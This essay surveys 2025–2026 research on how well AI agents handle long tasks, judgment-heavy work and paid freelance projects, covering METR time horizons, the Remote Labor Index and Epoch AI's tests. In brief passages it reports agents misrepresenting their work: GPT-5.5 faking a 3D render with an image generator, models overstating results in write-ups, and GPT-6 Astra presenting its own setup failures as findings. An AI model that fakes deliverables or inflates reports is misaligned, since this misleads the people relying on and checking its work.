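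Mittal also compared the shape of the decline with *r*ᴴ, which fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success typically stayed high up to some number of steps and then dropped sharply.

The worst results came from the hidden chain, the task most like real agent work. Seven of the nine models completed every two-step chain, but none completed more than a third of the 16-step chains. Here too, success fell faster than simple compounding would predict. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, completed 87% of the eight-step chains, so *r*ᴴ predicts 76% for 16 steps, but it completed only 13%.

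These figures are weak evidence of how far current agents can get. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are much weaker than agents that finish week-long tasks. Every success rate on the hidden chain is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about fifteen runs. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are even weaker evidence. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

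### Lost plans and lost goals

Counting errors does not show what went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on HORIZON, a benchmark of tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an actual agent takes more actions.

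They lengthened some tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as a permission check before changing a file. They lengthened others by combining several independent tasks into one, so that the agent had to keep track of more than one goal.

An AI judge then read the failed runs and sorted the causes into seven overlapping types. As tasks grew longer, faulty plans and memory failures made up a larger share of the causes. For example, one agent planned a database migration in the wrong order and deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. Another common failure was forgetting a condition from the original instructions.

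The AI judge matched human labels well on a sample of 40 runs, with a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The human annotators had a kappa of only 0.61 with each other, so the categories are somewhat blurred. Still, the shift towards planning and memory is a reason to doubt that the error rate per step stays constant in long tasks.

The same number of steps can also be harder in one setting than in another. A simulated robot that could reliably move one block might fail completely at a task that required three moves in a row, while web agents coped with three steps.

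Agents can lose track of their goal even when the task is no longer than before. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes research on web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of tasks with a short history. When the same tasks were placed in a longer history of interactions, the success rate fell below 10%, although the context still contained the necessary information. The agents mostly lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops. The review also covers a project in which programming agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated failed tool calls.

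Length therefore seems to hurt agents' performance in three ways. More steps allow more errors, longer inputs make each step harder, and a long history can make the agent lose track of the goal. A better model might reduce all three problems, but a scaffold that keeps the original instructions in view would mainly help with the last.

### Work where length hardly matters

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models do only slightly better on short office tasks than on long ones, which suggests that length is not the main obstacle for agents in every kind of work. The researchers took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalog of what people do in their jobs, and used GPT-5 to write realistic examples. Then 41 AI models answered them, and people with experience in each occupation rated the answers and estimated how long the work would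 take a person.

The researchers counted an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers met that standard. When a task took humans ten times longer, predicted success fell by only 6.6 percentage points from that average. They estimated a slope four times as steep from METR's data, which would lower a 60% success rate to 34% for the same increase in task time.

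They call METR's pattern a "crashing wave" because a modest improvement in the models suddenly makes a range of longer tasks possible. Their own results look more like a "rising tide", with newer models improving at about the same pace on short and long tasks. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025.

A nearly flat line also means that models failed on many short tasks, which is a problem for anyone who wants agents to work unsupervised. Even the best models in the survey were predicted to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less. If an accountant still has to read every answer, it hardly matters that answers to ten-hour tasks are almost as good as answers to one-hour tasks.

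Results on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects, support the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents' success rate was the same or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but took minutes to do some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours. The Center decided that time horizons were the wrong way to summarize these results.

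### Why do the results conflict?

METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds, and agents almost never fail those. Very short tasks could make the overall decline look steep. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones from METR's data, the slope barely changed, from −1.08 to −0.99. (These are changes in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in human time. The survey's own slope was −0.27.)

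Bad estimates of human time could have the opposite effect and flatten the survey's slope. If people had guessed the times at random, the slope would be zero. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones may explain part of the gap.

METR mostly tests software, but that alone does not seem to explain why its decline is steeper than the survey's. In the survey, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, close to the average. Slopes did vary by occupation, and about half of the job families showed no clear decline.

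The form of the work probably matters more. Each example in the survey was a self-contained request of about 150 words, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. They did not open files, use software or discover halfway through that an earlier assumption was wrong. The real task might take a person ten hours because the facts are scattered across an office, but the models were given those facts in the request, so it was not necessarily long-horizon work for them.

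This fits Mertens and colleagues' explanation of their equation. The curve should be steep if longer tasks need more dependent steps, and fairly flat if they mostly have more content. They did not count the steps, though, so this explanation of the slopes is plausible but untested.

Grading can also hide the effect of length or create it. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each separate item in a task right. On a task with 100 items, a program that passes only perfect results would pass the agent 37% of the time, while a reader who accepts mistakes on up to 2% of items would pass it 92% of the time. On a task with 1,000 items, the program would almost never pass it, and the reader would pass it more than 99% of the time. The same agent would seem to get worse with length when graded by the program and slightly better when graded by the reader.

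METR's scoring programs are often closer to the strict grader, and the survey's workers were probably closer to the lenient one. But the survey's line was no steeper when the researchers counted only answers better than an average worker's; its slope was −0.21. This is evidence against the grading explanation, but it isn't decisive, because someone can rate a polished answer highly and still miss a wrong number.

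Success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat as projects get longer. Single-answer tasks and lenient graders can't explain this, because agents used professional software for up to 24 hours per project and human judges compared their files with a professional's work. The mixture of trades is a better explanation. An agent might do worse on longer animation projects than on shorter ones, and likewise in coding, while the overall success rate stays flat because many of the short projects are in trades it can't do at all. The Center's overall comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of trade. The three models it tested also completed only 6% to 16% of projects, which left little room for success to fall.

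METR's evidence from other fields has the reverse problem, because the similar exponential trends it found come from the kinds of work where length does matter. The main analysis in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left out benchmarks where human time was too weak a guide to success. The cutoff was a fall of 0.25 in the log-odds of success per doubling of task length, for more than half of the models. The survey's slope works out at about 0.08 per doubling, so by METR's own rule a time horizon would not mean much there.

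The evidence supports length as a cause of failure within a given kind of work whose steps depend on each other, because success falls when researchers lengthen the task. But length is a poor guide to which of two different jobs an agent can do. An accountant would learn more by asking whether the agent has handled a similar ledger before than by asking how many hours the ledger takes.

### Can checking rescue long tasks?

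If errors compound, checking the work partway through should help a lot. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task. If the task is split into four parts of 25 steps, the agent gets each part right 78% of the time. If a perfect checker then sends every failed part back for one more try, the chance of finishing the whole task rises to 82%.

Zhao's arithmetic experiment offers some support. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct number, its failure rate returned to roughly the level of the short version. But someone had to supply the correct number. The bank's closing balance provides one for a ledger with almost no effort, but there is nothing comparable for the page explaining to the owner why profits fell.

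The calculation also assumes that an agent that fails a task is as likely to succeed on the second attempt as it was on the first. METR's repeated runs suggest that this is often wrong, since an agent usually fails the same task every time. A retry helps if the agent made an arithmetic mistake, but not if it misunderstands how the company records refunds. Correcting that misunderstanding would require a different model, better instructions or a person.

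People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. Human testers succeeded on about half of METR's original tasks at a length of 1.5 hours. With a constant chance of failing in each hour, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that better recovery might explain the difference, though he pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

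Agents have improved at this too. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs for their original paper and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

In the Remote Labor Index, agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. The Center for AI Safety got better results by adding a separate AI critic that opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for revision. But the Center also built an automated judge to grade the finished projects, and for the two newer models it graded, it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. To catch that,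 a checker has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes computer skills that the agents lack.

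## How good is agents' judgment when feedback is slow?

Checking can save a long task only if the checker can tell good work from bad. A checker can compare a ledger with the bank balance, but it may take a year to find out whether a research project was worth starting, and even then the result could be luck. Choosing the project is a judgment task, meaning one with no quick, clear test of success. If agents are bad at such tasks, a person has to keep making the choices, even if agents can complete week-long coding tasks in between.

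### Why training favors work that a program can check

AI companies train their models to act as agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and a program gives a score of 1 to the two fixes that pass all the tests and 0 to the other six. One common method strengthens whatever the model did in the two passing attempts, which scored 0.75 above the average of 0.25, and weakens what it did in the others, which scored 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

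This suits code because the tests are fast and cost almost nothing. A research direction is much harder to grade. If good choices of direction lead to a useful result 30% of the time and mediocre ones 20%, telling them apart by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) would take about 290 finished projects of each kind. At three months per project, those 580 projects would take 145 years of work.

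Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and math, as Newsroom America reports, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have seen the same speedup. Progress had not clearly accelerated on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, though Epoch AI had little early data for it and could have missed an acceleration. A program can score those problems too, so automatic scoring may not be enough to speed up progress unless companies also train models on that kind of work.

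There is less evidence from individual tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examines why agents do better on some of METR's tasks than their length predicts. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 yes-or-no features, including whether the agent could easily check its exact score. The features explained little, which the author attributed mostly to the data. METR's older tasks all come with scoring programs, so they are poorly suited to measuring the effect of not having one.

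Experts might be able to grade work that no program can. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether experts' ratings of arguments can be used to train models as well as test them. If they can, the lack of an automatic check would make training more expensive but not prevent it. However, expert ratings are slow to collect, and a model trained on them may learn what the experts like instead of what is correct.

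### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a few judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The reports on the first task seem to conflict. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports both findings, but words the first differently, saying that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use in its research.

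The findings are compatible if a design could just clear METR's bar and still not be worth adopting. On that reading, "borderline" describes the quality the best models had reached, and the evaluations were not useful to METR as they stood. Counting the usable designs would give zero for both years' models and miss the improvement.

Neither account gives ratings for evaluations that people designed under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a score of zero is hard to interpret, because researchers also have many ideas that their colleagues choose not to use. The score does mean that METR could not yet hand this part of its work to agents, even with its own staff picking the best designs.

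A separate dataset tests how closely models' judgments of arguments match those of experts. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts read a position on a topic such as decision theory or AI safety and a critique of it. They rated the critique on several scales, including how central its target was to the position, how successful the attack was and how much of the text was irrelevant. Epoch AI describes a larger version with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

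The "average" rating is often one person's opinion, because with 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, more than half of the arguments must have only a single rating. A model could therefore outscore individual experts by learning what experts in general tend to think, without noticing anything they had missed. Suppose that any two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5. A model that perfectly predicted the average view of all experts would have a correlation of about 0.71 with any one of them, compared with 0.5 for a second expert.

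Scores on the dataset rose with the models' general capability, but letting a model reason at length before it answered did not typically help. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) found something similar when language models repeatedly looked for counterexamples to a definition and revised it to handle them. For example, the Pope might be a counterexample to the definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man. More rounds made the analyses longer, but not necessarily better. More effort may only produce more text when an agent has no way to test whether its changes help. An agent debugging code does have one, because it can run the program after each change and keep only what works.

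### What happens when researchers delegate

OpenAI's researchers delegate a great deal of work to agents, which gives some idea of how the models perform outside benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

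OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. The first two rows below show its figures, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two are rough calculations that draw METR's type of curve through the two groups, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

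| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed, because success rates rose more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. If METR's horizons grew at their usual pace over the same seven months, the gap between benchmark and workplace horizons grew by about half at the 50% level and tripled at the 80% level.

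This may explain much of why Naam, who compared 80% horizons, found such a large and growing gap. The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes also matches the adjusted estimate for OpenAI that Faisal takes from Naam's analysis. But the calculation used tasks that take two to eight hours, far longer than 16 minutes, so the figure could easily be wrong. The 50% horizons need less extrapolation, and they suggest that agents became much more useful for work where a researcher can accept half the attempts failing.

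OpenAI measured a rise in agents' overall success rate from 23% to 46%, but cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Such a change could explain the whole rise, even if the agents didn't improve. For example, if agents always finished 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in routine tasks from 26% to 72% of the work would produce the same result.

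Such a large swing within one length of task seems unlikely. In September, OpenAI wrote that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the measured rise is smaller than the true improvement. The method adds uncertainty because the human times and the success rates are both estimates. Finishing without intervention is also an imperfect measure of doing the work well, since a researcher might accept a mediocre chart to save time or step in because the goal has changed.

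Agents' success varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). Checkable feedback does not explain this difference well, because a program can time inference code and compare its output with the correct output. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter or more familiar.

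All of these figures describe tasks that a researcher had already chosen and defined. An agent could succeed at them all without having to decide whether the experiment was a good idea. OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development" (quoted by Udinmwen in TechRadar, 2026).

### When agents have to find the idea

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as an improved one that human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

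In this test, the models could run experiments to learn whether a training method helped. Experiments were slower and more expensive than unit tests, so the models could not try thousands of ideas and keep the best. They had to judge which experiments were worth the money.

The comparison is hard for the models because the human method is one that worked, and nobody counted the human projects that failed in the same period. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. But whatever the right comparison is, both models' write-ups overstated their results, and a manager who read only the summaries would have thought the work had gone better than it had.

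Epoch AI also tried two newer models whose training data already included the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that finding the idea was only part of the difficulty. Such a test also becomes outdated quickly, because it no longer measures invention once the answer is in a model's training data.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using unpublished research. They gave agents two questions that human researchers had already worked on. The agents did all of the engineering, and the original researchers rejected both results. This would be expected if agents were better at coding than at judgment, but two questions are a very small sample. Agents that produced acceptable research three times out of four would still fail on both questions about 6% of the time. The original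 researchers may also have preferred answers that resembled their own.

### Proofs, where the check is exact

In the same months, agents solved famous problems in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science (September 2026) explains in *“Why would you ruin your career?”*. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by an internal model, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

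A computer has checked versions of both results line by line. Such a check makes huge numbers of attempts worthwhile. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of being right, and agents make 10,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is over 99.99%, and an exact checker will find it. Now suppose the checker wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts. About ten good attempts and a hundred bad ones would pass, so each attempt that passed would have only a 9% chance of being right. OpenAI's agents did not find their proof this way, because they worked together. But the example shows why, without an exact checker, the same effort spent on research proposals would leave someone to sort the good ones from the bad.

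Finding these proofs must have taken something like judgment. An agent has to decide which lemma to try and when to abandon an approach, and the final check can't evaluate a half-finished idea. This is some evidence that training on checkable problems can teach useful judgment about intermediate steps.

The agents' share of the judgment is disputed in the Navier–Stokes case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but not who had the idea or whether the problem was worth solving. Mathematicians had decided that both of these problems were worth solving long before the agents started.

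### Is the gap closing?

Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check work with AI not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks AI is a couple of years behind on this work, but that the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks and just take longer, because tasks vary in how easy they are to check. Todd also argues that some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over.

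Todd's leading example is the dataset of rated arguments. Models have improved on it steadily since 2023, and if that trend continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd reports similar progress on a test in which models commented on research notes about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The gains on both tests are evidence against the idea that models improve only on tasks where a program can check the answer.

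Another of Todd's examples is a benchmark of research taste, the ability to pick good problems and design informative experiments. Models design experiments to improve some outcome, such as how well a model performs a task after further training. They score higher if they reach a given performance with less computing power. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But the goal is fixed and results arrive fairly soon. Like Epoch AI's test, the benchmark measures how well models choose experiments, but it doesn't test whether they can choose what to work on.

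Naam thinks benchmarks in general have this bias, because the easiest tasks for forecasters to use are those a program can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be cleaner than real work. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents the dataset of rated arguments as one of three benchmarks meant to help fill this gap by testing reasoning where experiments can't provide practical feedback. Human ratings make this possible, but they can show only whether a model agrees with experts today, not whether the experts will turn out to be right.

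Todd and Naam are closer on the size of the gap than their conclusions suggest. At the current pace, a two-year lag is a factor of about 100 in horizons, which is larger than the 33-fold difference Naam found at OpenAI. They disagree about what happens next. If judgment stays two years behind, agents will reach today's coding ability in work that needs judgment around the end of 2028, but it could take much longer if the lag is growing.

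Models are clearly getting better at judgment tasks. It is much less clear whether they are improving faster on these than on checkable work, as they would have to for their judgment to catch up. Faisal concludes that progress is "far slower" where nobody can say what good work looks like. METR's results are too sparse to show this, because they include few judgment tasks and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

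Some of the difficulty is that researchers need questions that people have already answered well but that are new to the agents, and each new model has been trained on more of the published answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by using unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but only until the papers come out, and someone has to do each piece of research first.

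## How much paid computer work can agents do without help?

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how much paid computer work agents can do alone. It uses 240 freelance projects that professionals have already completed from clients' briefs. AI models have probably never seen these projects, because the files mostly stayed on the clients' and professionals' own computers.

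### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, game development, data analysis and animation. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large projects raise the average time to 29 hours.

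An agent gets a brief and input files, such as photographs or a voice recording, and must return finished work. Trained graders and subject experts compare its files with the professional's. They decide whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, consider it as good as the professional's, or find it better. The automation rate is the share of projects rated "as good" or "better". Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but work could meet the listed items and still fall below professional standards.

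The graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but when almost all the work is bad, graders can agree that often by rejecting nearly everything. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The graders' agreement matters more now that agents complete a large share of the projects.

The choice of projects could push the automation rate up or down. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with other people, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as getting a website to rank higher in search results. Both would probably have been hard for agents. But the team also left out back-end software, which is hard to display on their grading website, and gave less weight to software, research and writing than earlier benchmarks did. Scale AI's research director, Bing Liu, said in Tech Brew (2025) that agents already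 did well at writing reports and solving software problems. So an automation rate of 41% would not mean that agents can do 41% of all remote work.

Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the projects, because publishing the rest would let them leak into training data. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* entry in its benchmark directory "Not enough info".

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 38. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, equivalent to 99 projects.

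| Agent | Automation rate | Grading and set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | Human graders; no prescribed scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Human graders; Claude Cowork scaffold |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Human graders; up to $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Human graders; up to $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Human graders; up to $150 per project |
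| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Reported by Anthropic, at high effort |

The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could easily be chance.

Part of the earlier rise may have come from a better set-up. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one, and a second agent to criticize the work. Opus 4.6 used a different scaffold, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the improvement since then came from the models themselves.

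Likewise, the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% can be credited entirely to the model only if the scaffold, budget and grading stayed the same. Among newer models, Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly half of Fable 5.2's rate. However, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

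A higher success rate also makes an agent more worth trying. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, its 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 per success, compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. With 99 successes, the same budget would come to about $360 per success. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which ones had succeeded.

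Mazeika and colleagues propose "autoflation", the percentage by which agents reduce the total cost of a set of projects. The calculation uses the agent's cost for each project it completes for less than the professional's price, and the professional's price for the rest. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $1,500, and an agent completes the two small ones for $50 each. The automation rate is 67%, but the total cost falls only from $1,800 to $1,600, so autoflation is 11%. Because the calculation treats failed attempts as free, it describes the savings of a client who knew in advance which projects to give to the agent.

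### Why a client would reject the work

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) in place of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The agent received a photograph of the original ring and a table of specifications. It had to rebuild the ring in design software, fit the setting around the new stone, and deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

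The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional on close inspection. The prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. The client would have needed a designer to rework them, but might not have noticed the problem without some knowledge of jewelry.

Fable 5 also fell short on the Center's two other examples, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and the bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 had faked a picture. The newer models' animation was smoother and matched the voiceover better, and their floor plans were more accurate, but a client still would not have accepted either project as finished work.

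Some of the failures at launch were easy to spot. Tech Brew reported that agents handed in corrupt or empty files and left out parts of what the client had asked for. Others were already less obvious. The Washington Post (2026) described a dashboard of World Happiness Report data on which the AI results looked adequate at first glance. If less obvious flaws are replacing empty files as the typical failure, agents will need less correction, but clients will find it harder to tell when the work needs correcting.

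### Why the automated judge was too generous

The Center for AI Safety set a single threshold for its automated judge so that it accepted about as many projects from four older models as people had. With the same threshold, the judge accepted far too many projects from two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
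| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, it must have accepted at least 11% of the newer models' unacceptable work. It cannot have accepted much more than 3% of the older models' unacceptable work. The judge was therefore more than three times as likely to accept unacceptable work from the newer models as from the older ones.

This makes sense if the older models' failures were more obvious. A threshold that keeps out empty files might let through an attractive picture with a malformed 3D model behind it. Agents are getting better at the computer skills they would need to catch such flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes. But the agents that produce the work are improving too, so a judge calibrated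 on one generation could still be too lenient with the next.

The judge was better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so developers could use it to check whether a new model has improved. It is much less useful to a client who wants to know whether a finished project is good enough. For example, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, which is higher than the 15.8% that people gave Fable 5.

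The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to its agents has similar limits. It sends work back until it has no more objections or the budget runs out. The critic helped agents do better work with a larger budget, though the Center gives no figure for the improvement.

A critic can improve the next draft by finding some real faults, even if it isn't a reliable judge. If the agent left out the yellow-gold image of the ring, almost any critic would notice. But if neither the agent nor the critic has learned how a professional would shape the prongs, more rounds of criticism will add to the cost without improving their shape.

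### Can AI do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on work its own employees do regularly. The idea came from an earlier Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, who argued that people should pick real tasks from their jobs and regularly check how well AI can do them. The AI failed every task Ho tried, but Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version from October 2026, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. A new employee could have shown a colleague a draft, so in that respect the test was harder for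 the models.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on Epoch AI's checklists. That is still a failing score, because Epoch AI hands a task over to an agent only when the work meets every requirement. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

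The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An agent could complete most steps of such an experiment and still produce a misleading report. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still made a chart too crowded to communicate its point.

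An agent's checklist score can rise a long way before the agent fully completes many tasks. Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. Its average score is 95%, but it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. At 99% per requirement, its average score is only four points higher, but it meets all 20 about 82% of the time. This may help explain why Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact to grow as agents reach the required quality on more tasks.

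Agents have already become good enough at one task, making a basic chart, that Epoch AI removed it from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult but also hides progress. If the chart had stayed as a twelfth task with a perfect score, the leading agents' average score would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks they could do would have gone from zero to one.

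*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard for Epoch AI's employees. Earlier that month, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Fable 5.1 had scored 166. Fable 5.2 may also have improved at Epoch AI's work, since failing to meet the standard does not show how close a model came.

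The October results also conflict less with the Remote Labor Index than they seem to. GPT-6 Astra completed about 21% of the index's freelance projects. An agent with a 21% chance of success on each of 11 tasks would fail all of them about 7% of the time, and Epoch AI had already removed a task that a model could do. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a small sample. A less demanding employer might have accepted the crowded chart.

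### Why other tests give different answers

Two other tests of office work gave very different impressions of AI when they came out. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administrative work. APEX-Agents covers consulting, investment banking and law, and is backed by Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers.

| Test | What the score measures | Leading result |
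|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Checklist items met | 65%, October 2026 |
| GDPval | Quality compared with professionals' work | Near parity, October 2025 |
| APEX-Agents | Correct results | About 24%, at launch |

These percentages measure different things. An agent that met 65% of the checklist for every freelance project might not complete any of them, so 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index could be the greater achievement. The GDPval and APEX-Agents results come from older models, so they probably understate what current models can do.

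In October 2025, models were near parity with people on GDPval's tasks, but the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues took the GDPval results as evidence that AI could help people with their work, but not as a measure of whether it could finish whole projects. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI found that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

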